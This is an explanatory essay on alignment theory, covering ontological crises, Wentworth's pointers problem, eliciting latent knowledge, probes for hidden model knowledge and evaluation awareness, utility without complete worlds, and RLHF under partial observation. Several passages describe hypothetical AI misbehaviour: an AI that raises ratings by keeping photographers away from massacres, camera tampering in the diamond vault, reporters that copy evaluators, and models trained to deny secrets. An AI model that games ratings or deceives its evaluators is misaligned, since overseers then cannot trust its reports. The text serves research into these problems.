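Rewarding the agent only when its history makes clear that the task is done can help, because it then has a reason to seek observations that show this. A plant robot that earns nothing for roots it hasn't checked will check them, and its model will have to include them. Its designers would also have to give it a way to check the roots without digging up the plant, and put a high enough value on the living plant that it doesn't dig anyway.

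## When the agent's model does not contain the things people value

Hibbard's agent searches its learned model for whatever matches the designers' description. A better model may contain no match, since new theories often leave out things that older ones included. For example, designers who want the agent to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model of physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it isn't obvious how the agent should calculate its utility.

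An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties that its world model represents. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an ontological crisis, in which the agent adopts a new ontology but its utility function is still defined in terms of the old one. The agent can't plan until it has translated the function into the new ontology. AIXI avoids the crisis because its utility depends only on its inputs, which keep the same form when its beliefs change. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world and the inputs are only a proxy for it, as the delusion box also shows.

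### From four squares to five

De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, which already have utilities. Write U₀ for the old utility function and φ(r | s) for the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state r of the old. The new utility function is then

U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U₀(r)

To find φ, the agent ignores the names of the states and compares how the two models behave. It also needs a translation ψ in the other direction. If the translations are good, the agent should be able to translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold with the models swapped. The two models should also predict similar observations for a state and its translation.

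For each action x, let T₀^x and T₁^x be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observation probabilities. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σ_x [ D(T₁^x ‖ ψT₀^xφ) + D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. It is zero only if the two are identical. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula multiplies tables whose sizes don't fit.)

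In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search for φ and ψ ten times from random starting points. The search settled on several different solutions, and the best of them translated the squares like this:

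| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

The example works because the right end has its own observation. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent on the third of the four squares, which is one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the longer corridor, the square one step from the right end is square 4, while the square two steps from the left end is still square 3. The translation gives square 4 a utility of 1 and square 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. If the designers meant the square two steps from the left end, the agent is in the wrong place, and neither model contains information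 it could have used to detect the error.

The translation also gives poor predictions in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from square 3 reaches square 4, but predicting this move through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

A worse ambiguity arises when the old model has a symmetry, meaning that some of its states could swap places without changing any prediction. The plant robot's moisture sensor gives the same readings for healthy and rotting roots, and the two conditions are interchangeable in its model. For every translation that matches healthy roots to healthy roots, another matches them to rotting roots and has the same score. A search from random starting points is equally likely to find either. If the designers had added 6 to the utility of healthy roots and subtracted 6 for rotting ones, the robot could prefer rotting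 roots after the translation.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent would then never lack a utility function, but some of the translations might be wrong.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when an AI tries to act on a person's values, because the person and the AI may have different models. John Wentworth describes it in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) by treating the person as an ideal agent that maximises expected utility. Most of the variables in the person's world model are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from light and sound, and their values are about those inferred things.

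People also value the things themselves, not their estimates of them. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't just want to believe that the friend is happy. In a review of his post, Wentworth gives the example of paying to have your name etched on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. You would care whether your name was really there, even though you might never find out if it was missing.

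An AI that learns from people's judgements can easily learn to serve their estimates instead of the things they value. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already knows that the genocide matters, its pictures probably won't show it, and the person will rank that world about as high as one without a genocide. If a few pictures of mass graves do appear, most likely from news reports, the AI may learn only that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news.

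For example, suppose people rate 100 worlds from pictures, and a massacre is under way in ten of them. The pictures reveal four of the massacres. Those four worlds get a rating of 0 and the other 96 get 10, so the average is 9.6. If the raters had known about all ten massacres, the average would have been 9.0. An AI could raise the average rating to 9.8 by preventing half of the massacres, including two of the visible ones, or to 10 by keeping photographers away from all of them. An AI that maximises ratings prefers the second policy, even though it saves nobody.

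Asking people to rank the AI's actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't avoid this problem. As Wentworth points out, people can't predict all the effects of an action, their models may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into their models at all. A person in premodern times, for example, could hardly have ranked two proposals for genetic engineering.

### No match, several matches, and things nobody thought about

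Even an AI that tried to serve the values themselves would have to find the right variables in its own model, and sometimes there aren't any. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, an accurate model doesn't contain them. This may not matter much if the person only lights incense occasionally. It matters more if a whole community bases its reasons for honesty, hard work and not killing relatives on what the ghosts of its ancestors would want. If its members learned the truth, they might not know what to value, and might not trust their own first reactions. An AI that deleted every value involving ghosts would be making a large moral decision for them.

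In other cases, the AI's model contains too many candidates for what people value. Wentworth observes that people care about hidden differences between things that look alike, such as whether a smiling person is happy or only grimacing. An AI might have separate variables for the person's facial muscles, reported mood and brain activity. If these agree in every example people have judged, the AI can't tell from the examples which one people mean by happiness. The third square of de Blanc's corridor had the same problem with only two candidates.

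People also value things they have never evaluated. Wentworth explains this with lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which a program calculates a value only when it is needed. This lets a program work with an infinite list in finite memory. Similarly, a person's utility might be a sum of terms, one for each person in the world, but choosing between two actions requires comparing only the terms that the actions would change. Someone in London can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger, because almost nothing the Londoner does has a predictable effect there.

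A record of someone's choices, however complete, therefore doesn't show how much they value things their choices couldn't affect. For a similar reason, no one could tell the two plant robots apart until someone gave them a fungicide. Like the fungicide, a powerful AI may make new choices possible, including ones that affect millions of strangers whom the people it learned from never had to consider.

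Wentworth concludes that if the AI plans with the person's model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but if it plans with its own model, the person's utility function may have no defined inputs.

### Will a capable AI learn human concepts anyway?

One reply is that the agent's model and ours probably won't differ so much. Many human concepts are useful for prediction, so an agent that predicts well has a reason to learn them. Wentworth himself points out that even an alien with a radically different model could notice that the pattern we call a tree occurs all over the Earth, and that examining one tree provides information about the others. The reply is stronger for language models, which learn by predicting what people write. A model could hardly predict what people say about happiness without representing something close to the concept.

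Wentworth argues that the hard part is identifying which variable in the AI's model corresponds to the human concept and making that variable the input to the AI's utility function. Designers must still do both even if the AI already has the concept. A model that predicts people well will also represent what an observer would conclude about someone's happiness, and when people would use the word "happy". If designers train the AI on people's judgements, these variables fit the training data at least as well as happiness does.

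Other replies try to define success from the person's point of view. According to a review published with Wentworth's post, the researcher Abram Demski holds that the AI should use the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that the person would be rational to run it. According to the review, such an AI could still do better than the person, despite having the same beliefs and values, because it can have other sensors and more computing power.

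Suppose someone wants to be free of depression and thinks of it as a single hidden condition, but the AI's more detailed model contains only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI shouldn't aim to convince the person that the depression is gone, and it shouldn't use the person's simpler model either, because its help would then be worse. But people can reasonably believe that a good psychiatrist judges their depression better than they do. They could trust the AI's estimates in the same way if they had good reason to believe that those estimates track the real condition. Agreement with the person's own estimates would not be enough, since the AI could bring it about by deceiving the person.

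The review suggests a different way to keep the utility function defined. It starts from a fixed, deliberately loose model, and the agent considers only hypotheses that come with a mapping into that model. For the corridor, the loose model could have three states: the left end, the right end and everywhere between. Moving right from "between" would lead either to "between" or to the right end, with no probabilities specified. The four-square and five-square models both fit this loose model, so the goal of standing at the right end keeps its meaning when the agent switches from one to the other.

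This is neater than searching for a translation after the fact, but the designers have to make the loose model correct from the start. The utility function can't use any distinction that the loose model leaves out, such as the one between squares 2 and 3. If the loose model contains ghosts, the agent must include ghosts in every theory it considers.

### The guarded diamond

If an AI's model does contain the things people value, the designers could try asking it about them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond in a high-tech vault to explain why this is hard. The Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is de Blanc's problem, except that a machine has to learn the translation from examples.

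The vault holding the diamond has a camera and many anti-theft devices that are too complicated for a person to operate. A neural network called the predictor takes the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best. Some of these sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

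The predictor must in some sense represent the theft, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show after the tampering. So the designers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in scenes people can't follow.

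Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the room. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

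| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and blocks the camera clumsily | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves no sign a person could detect | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a network according to the difference between its answers and the labels. On the first three rows, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same error and training doesn't favour either. Their answers differ on the fourth row, but the people who write the labels don't know what happened there, so they can't label it correctly. If the training data includes such a scene, they will label it "yes". If ten of 10,000 scenes are like this, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,990, so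 the mistaken labels push training towards the wrong reporter.

### Better labels and tests of the reporter's workings

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies by looking for any plausible case where each would fail. The first remedy is to get better labels by having one person operate the vault, try to fool others who are watching, and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer would get the wrong answer. A reporter that copies an observer who checks all hundred would match the labels, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

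AI assistants could help people understand more through ordinary scientific work, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. A program could instead search directly for the model of the world that would help people predict best. However, this model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it would face their own ontological crisis and no longer know how to label the scenes.

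The other remedies favour reporters based on how they calculate their answers. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts, so a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator. But as the predictor's model diverges from human concepts, those definitions become more complicated, perhaps without limit, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

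Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty for computing time. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a direct translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator must infer it again from the video. They found no way to be sure that the training scenes would be hard enough for this saving to matter, but they don't rule the idea out.

Penalising a reporter that waits for the predicted video before it answers can backfire. Suppose a skilled thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for waiting could then answer "yes" because people will believe the diamond is safe.

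In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either be well on the way to solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or understand clearly why it is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that partly explains why it is hard. Using causal influence diagrams, the paper defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. If an agent is capable enough and knows enough, its truthful and honest answers coincide, so developers who reward correct answers also reward honest ones.

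This doesn't make the agent honest where the developers can't check. Suppose training treats all agents that perform optimally in the training situations as equally good. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in those situations but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that copies the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator.

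The theorem for a perfect evaluator rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some networks than others that give the same answers, for example because small adjustments reach them more easily, and nobody knows whether this favours the direct translator. The theorem does suggest that developers should look at more than the answers. It also assumes that the agent and the developers have the same variables in their models, so it doesn't cover ontological crises. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would even mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model.

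### Reading hidden facts from models

Researchers can examine more than a network's answers by reading its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They usually use a linear probe, which predicts a fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the activations. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that activations contain directions related to truth and that a method without labels could recover them.

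*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provided a sharper test, using 12 datasets and models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually found the correct answer anyway, especially in the middle layers of the network. This was encouraging because the models retained the knowledge that their answers contradicted. But the researchers knew all the right answers, so a probe that detected what a well-informed person would conclude could have done just as well. The case that matters, the fourth row of the diamond table, is hard to test.

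More recent results show how much the early successes depended on convenient data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the usual test sets have three helpful properties: no feature of the statements stands out more than their truth, the training data are balanced, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that lacked each property and tested a range of methods that used either no labels or labels only for easy questions. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. In the vault, whether a scene looks safe to a person could easily stand out more than whether it is safe.

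*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests something closer to a hidden belief, namely whether a model takes itself to be under evaluation without saying so. Researchers trained a model to produce a marker of this awareness, then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before the model began to reason. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random case with the marker above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of ten probes had a median of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. Probes that relied on the difference between contrasting examples had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but fell below 0.5 on another set, so a researcher who tested it only on the first set would have thought it worked.

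Sometimes it is easier to get a secret out of a model by talking to it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one wrote replies that suited a user of a particular sex. A second, smaller model then tried to guess the secret, with or without help from various tools. The most successful tools worked only with text and had the trained model continue a passage someone else had begun. With these tools, the smaller model correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's sex more than 90 percent of the time (a blind guess at the user's sex would be right half the time). The tools did much worse with the secret word, though asking the trained model to reveal it in another language helped.

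Tools that read the activations also improved the guesses in most settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without activating its knowledge of the secret, so the activations often contain nothing about it to read. In an earlier draft, the same tools looked far better on the secret word because they had trained that model without unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. The advantage disappeared when they added some to the training data.

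These models were small by present standards, and they learned their secrets in a single round of training. A secret learned over a long course of training might be more spread out and harder to find. The searchers also had concepts for all of the secrets, which were a word, an instruction and a person's sex, and they knew what kind of thing they were looking for. If the predictor in the vault represents a theft in terms that no person has ever used, someone reading its activations won't know what to look for.

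Two proposals from 2026 try to get the model to do the translating. *Split Personality Training* trains a second personality inside the model to report on the model's internal states, which it can access directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives the model a label for how strong the oversight of each training example is. In use, the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This would help if the model extrapolates correctly from real evaluators to an ideal one. But no real evaluator can provide examples of ideal oversight, so the model could instead learn to give the answer that would satisfy the best evaluator in its training.

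## The button that must be pressed some day: utility without complete worlds

Every utility function discussed so far takes as input a complete description of a state, a history or the full run of a program. An ontological crisis can leave the agent without that input. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent can have preferences without any complete description of the world.

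He attacks a view that he calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

1. An agent's beliefs are about complete worlds, each of which is one possible physical configuration of the universe.
2. Its preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each world.
3. That function is computable.

Demski doesn't recall anyone defending all three in print, and admits that he may be attacking a straw man. But each part is tempting. The third looks like common sense, because an agent is a computer program and it's hard to see how it could use a utility function that no program can calculate. The first two require a lot from the utility function. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and the designers value beauty, the function has to include something that detects beauty in them.

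### A simple preference that no program can compute

Suppose designers want a robot to press a certain button some day, and don't care which day. The utility is 1 if the robot ever presses it and 0 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless row of digits, with a 1 for each day the robot presses the button and a 0 for each day it doesn't.

A function like this is computable if some program can calculate its value to within any margin of error we choose, and then stop. With a margin of 0.1, if the row contains a 1, the program can find it and return 1. If the row is all zeros, the program must still stop somewhere, perhaps after a thousand digits, and return a value close to 0. But it would return the same value for a world in which the button is first pressed on day 1,001, where the correct value is 1. Reading more digits before stopping only moves the error to a later day. So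 no program computes this utility function, even though the preference is easy to understand.

The argument rules out every utility function for which the distant future can always make a large difference. A computable utility function must be continuous, which means that for any margin of error, some finite number of days determines the value to within that margin. "Press within 1,000 days" meets this condition. So does a utility of 0.99^t for a first press on day t, since a first press after day 1,000 is worth less than 0.00005. But neither is equivalent to wanting the button pressed some day. A robot with the first utility function has no reason to press on day 1,001, and a robot with the second always prefers to make its first press sooner.

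The robot never has a whole world in front of it, though, so it only needs to calculate the probability that it will ever press the button, given what has happened so far, and not the utility of a whole world. Demski gives the example of an agent whose initial probability for a first press on day t is 2^−(t+1), so 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/(1 + 2^n) after n days without a press, which is 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/1025 after ten. These numbers are easy to compute, and since pressing guarantees a utility of 1, the agent presses at once.

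### Probabilities and utilities for events

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory that works with such numbers directly. Probability and utility (Jeffrey's word was "desirability") both belong to events. An event is a proposition such as "the robot presses the button this year", and "and", "or" and "not" combine events into further events. If X and Y can't both happen, then

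U(X or Y) = (P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

Let X be "the robot doesn't press the button this year but does later", with a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 1. Let Y be "the robot never presses it", with a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 0. Then "X or Y" means that the robot doesn't press the button this year, and its utility is

(0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

Someone who starts from complete worlds would calculate the 0.25 from more basic numbers. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, no number is more basic than the others. The agent may assign a utility to a year without a press before considering what might happen afterwards. Once it considers this, its numbers have to satisfy the formula, so an agent that had settled on 0.5 would have to change at least one of them.

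Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, shows why there may be no final outcomes to start from. How good it is to swim with friends depends on how likely you are to get cramp, and how bad it is to get cramp while swimming depends on how likely you are to drown. Bolker assumed that every possible event divides into more specific ones in this way, so in his version of the theory no event is specific enough to be a complete world.

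Bolker derived the probabilities and utilities from an agent's ranking of events. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous in a certain sense, and it must meet two further conditions. One of these, averaging, requires that if X is better than Y, "X or Y" ranks between them. Broome points out that this is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because events keep their own probabilities and the agent doesn't have to rank mixtures in arbitrary proportions.

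The other condition, impartiality, is about a test of whether two equally good events are also equally probable. We join each event by "or" to the same third event, which is better or worse than both, and check whether the two results are still equally good. Impartiality requires the answer to be the same whichever third event we use. Broome finds this unsatisfactory as an axiom, because it is hard to see why anyone would accept it without already believing in expected utility. He adds that Savage's theory includes an axiom with the same fault.

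Savage also required agents to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, which an agent must rank even if it considers such an act impossible. Savage's agent assigns no probabilities to its own acts, whereas in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory "I will press the button tomorrow" is an event like any other. Their theory suits the button example well because the robot is unsure about its own future behaviour.

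Probabilities for one's own acts create another problem. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each act nicely or nastily. You get 5 each if both of you are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose your twin thinks so much like you that she makes the same choice nine times in ten. Then the event "I act nicely" has a utility of 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a utility of 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect hers, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nastily. Most people therefore think an agent that picks the act with the higher utility makes a mistake here.

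Broome answers that the theory measures how good it would be to learn that something is true, which is a separate question from what to do. You would indeed be glad to learn that you were going to act nicely. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates the framework from the rule for choosing an act, and notes that causal rules can work within the same framework.

### What the preferences leave open

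In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem the probabilities are given, and preferences fix utility up to scale and origin. Jeffrey and Bolker's agent ranks fewer things, so its preferences fix less. According to the theorem that Broome reports, if P and U represent an agent's preferences, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) · (c·U(A) + d)

U′(A) = (a·U(A) + b) / (c·U(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, every possible event has a positive P′, and the new probabilities sum to one. With a = 1.3, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the button example becomes:

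| Event | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot presses this year | 0.2 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| It doesn't press this year but does later | 0.2 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| It never presses | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| It doesn't press this year | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Both sets of numbers rank all events in the same order, but under the first the robot will probably never press the button, and under the second it probably will. Even someone who knew all of the agent's preferences couldn't tell which of these it believed. The ambiguity about probabilities disappears if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, or if we also know which events it considers more probable than others. It would be a problem for anyone trying to infer P and U from the agent's choices, but not for a designer who writes them into the agent.

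### Objections to the case against utility functions

A utility function on worlds fits into Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. The utility of an event is the average utility of the worlds in which it happens, weighted by their probabilities given the event. These averages automatically obey the formula for "X or Y". So the theory is not an argument against utility functions in general, and Demski agrees that he argued only against one particular view that includes them.

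He later explained that he had combined three points in one contrast: beliefs can be about events without any underlying worlds, utilities can too, and if utilities are about events, it is less strange for the function on worlds that would justify them to be uncomputable. He thinks this matters for agents that are programs, since a program might compute the utility of every event it considers even though no computable function on worlds would give the same values. He acknowledges that he hasn't shown this in detail.

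Another objection is that the button's utility function seems hard to compute only because of how we described the worlds. If there were just two worlds, "pressed some day" and "never pressed", computing it would be trivial. Demski replies that the robot observes one day at a time, and two worlds are too few to describe what it sees. We could keep the row of digits and put an extra digit in front to record whether a press ever comes. But then a 1 followed by endless zeros would contradict itself, and no program could detect the contradiction by reading finitely many digits.

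The most damaging objection, from a review published with the essay, keeps the button but changes the probabilities. In its example, coin tosses write a random computer program at the beginning of time, and someone presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The probability of any pattern of presses in the first thousand days is computable, because a program can read only a limited number of coin tosses in a thousand steps. But the probability of a press some day is the probability that a random program ever stops. This number, called Chaitin's constant, can't be computed to arbitrary accuracy. Running the programs for longer gives higher lower bounds, but there is no way to tell how far they are from the true value. An agent with these beliefs therefore can't compute the utility of its own situation, even if utility is defined on events instead of worlds.

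The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would prefer to understand the computable ones properly first. Nor does the reviewer think that Jeffrey and Bolker solve the problem of ontological crises, since they don't explain what language the events are in or how their utilities should change as the agent learns. (Demski's later essay *coherent care* would let the set of events itself change.)

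Demski goes further than Jeffrey and Bolker and would give up exact calculation altogether. He relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, such as whether a program stops, before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities behave like market prices and keep changing as the computation continues. The agent may revise its probabilities and utilities in any way, provided that nobody can easily construct a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. This lets the agent act in the random-program case, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's estimate ever approaches the true value, so the reviewer remained unconvinced.

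### An agent that always means to press

With the original button, any doubt about the future is enough to make the agent press now, but a benefit from waiting can lead it never to press. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which first pressing on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing is worth 0. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day would be better, so there is no best policy. An agent that waits whenever tomorrow looks better waits forever and gets 0. A designer who only wants to come close to the limit of 1 can tell the agent to press on day 100, which is worth 0.99.

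Whether an agent waits depends on q, the probability it assigns to pressing on some later day if it doesn't press today. Waiting is worth less than q, so the agent waits only if q is greater than 1 − 1/t. If q stays at 0.95, it will press by day 20. An agent that updates a fixed prior by Bayes' rule and gives never pressing a probability above zero can't put off the press forever, because each day without a press rules out one of the alternatives to never pressing, and q eventually falls towards zero.

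An agent that uses logical induction has no such protection. Demski points out that it could procrastinate forever while coherently believing every day that it will soon stop. It would be choosing the best action according to its own beliefs, yet it would never press the button as its designers wanted. He regards this as an alignment problem and suggests that human feedback might correct it, but he leaves open how in the essay.

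### Turning utility into reward

Most designers who train agents by reinforcement learning write a reward function instead of a utility function over whole histories. *Utility versus Reward function* shows when the two are equivalent for an agent that calculates every probability exactly. They are always equivalent when the number of steps is fixed. Adding up the rewards in a history gives its utility, as in a POMDP. A designer can turn a utility function into rewards by choosing any default policy and calculating, at each step, the utility the agent would expect if it followed that policy from then on. The reward at each step is the change in this expected utility.

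Suppose the robot has three days to press the button. If the default policy is never to press, the expected utility is 0 until the robot presses and 1 afterwards, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for its first press. If the default is to press on the third day, the expected utility is 1 from the start, and the only nonzero reward is −1, which the robot gets if the third day ends and it has never pressed. The two totals always differ by 1, so both reward functions favour the same policies.

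This can fail when there is no last day. If the default policy is certain to press the button eventually, the expected utility is 1 after every finite history. All the rewards are then 0, so a robot that never presses the button gets the same total reward as one that does.

Without discounting, a default of never pressing still works, with a reward of 1 for the first press. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a first press must grow without limit to keep the same discounted value, reaching about 2.7 on day 100 and about 23,000 on day 1,000. Bounded rewards with ordinary discounting always add up to a continuous utility function, so they can't express the preference that the button be pressed some day.

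Some utility functions can't be expressed as a total of rewards, even if the rewards are unlimited. Suppose the designers want the robot to press the button infinitely often, so the utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it ever stops for good. Suppose also that some reward function's total always equals this utility. The robot could press every day until its running total passes 2/3, which must happen because pressing forever would bring the total to 1. It could then stop until the total falls below 1/3, which must also happen because stopping forever would bring the total to 0. If it keeps alternating, it presses infinitely often but its total never settles at 1, so no such reward function exists.

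Continuity also affects what an agent can learn. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited amount of experience. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, which includes every continuous objective when there are finitely many actions and observations. The paper also cites an earlier proof that PAC-learning is impossible for infinite-horizon objectives in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "some day" and "infinitely often".

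Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that works once in a million presses on average and one that never works. If it wants a button to work some day, however long it takes, it must find out which is which. The smaller the chance of success, the more trials it needs, and if the chance can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials is always enough.

### AIXI with a utility function of its own

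Wyeth and Hutter keep complete histories in their extension of AIXI but require the utility function to be continuous, and they prove that a best policy then always exists. A best policy can also exist without continuity. The original button preference is discontinuous, but if the button is sure to work, pressing it at once is a best policy. In other discontinuous cases, such as the 1 − 1/t version, a best policy may not exist.

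Their agent has another difficulty with unfinished worlds. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Other researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, which means the designer has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. On this view, the history continues but the agent has no idea how, and it evaluates each policy by the worst way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations.

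Whether missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1, the lowest reward in this example, at every step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers the risky action.

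The two interpretations would agree if a reward of 0 were possible and no reward were negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they also say ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

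## Human raters who see only part of what the AI did

Developers of language models mostly rely on people's judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and rarely write a utility function by hand. For each pair of outputs from a model, people pick the better one. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama have all gone through some version of this.

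The raters who make the comparisons may see only part of what the AI did. Someone who asks an assistant to research a question sees the answer, but not the web pages the assistant read. Someone who asks it to install software may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in such cases. Unlike the agent in a POMDP, the AI here can see the state, but the rater can't.

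### How good the work looks

Let s be a complete run of states and G(s) its return, the total reward the rater would give it if she saw everything. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that she does see everything, and that she prefers run s to run s′ with probability

σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better run. If β is 2 and one run's return is higher by 1, she picks that run 88 percent of the time. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

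Now suppose that the rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which run produced it, and judges by the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

A policy π then has two values. One is how good its runs are on average, and the other is how good they look to the rater:

J(π) = Σ_s P(s | π) · G(s)

J_obs(π) = Σ_s P(s | π) · G_obs(s)

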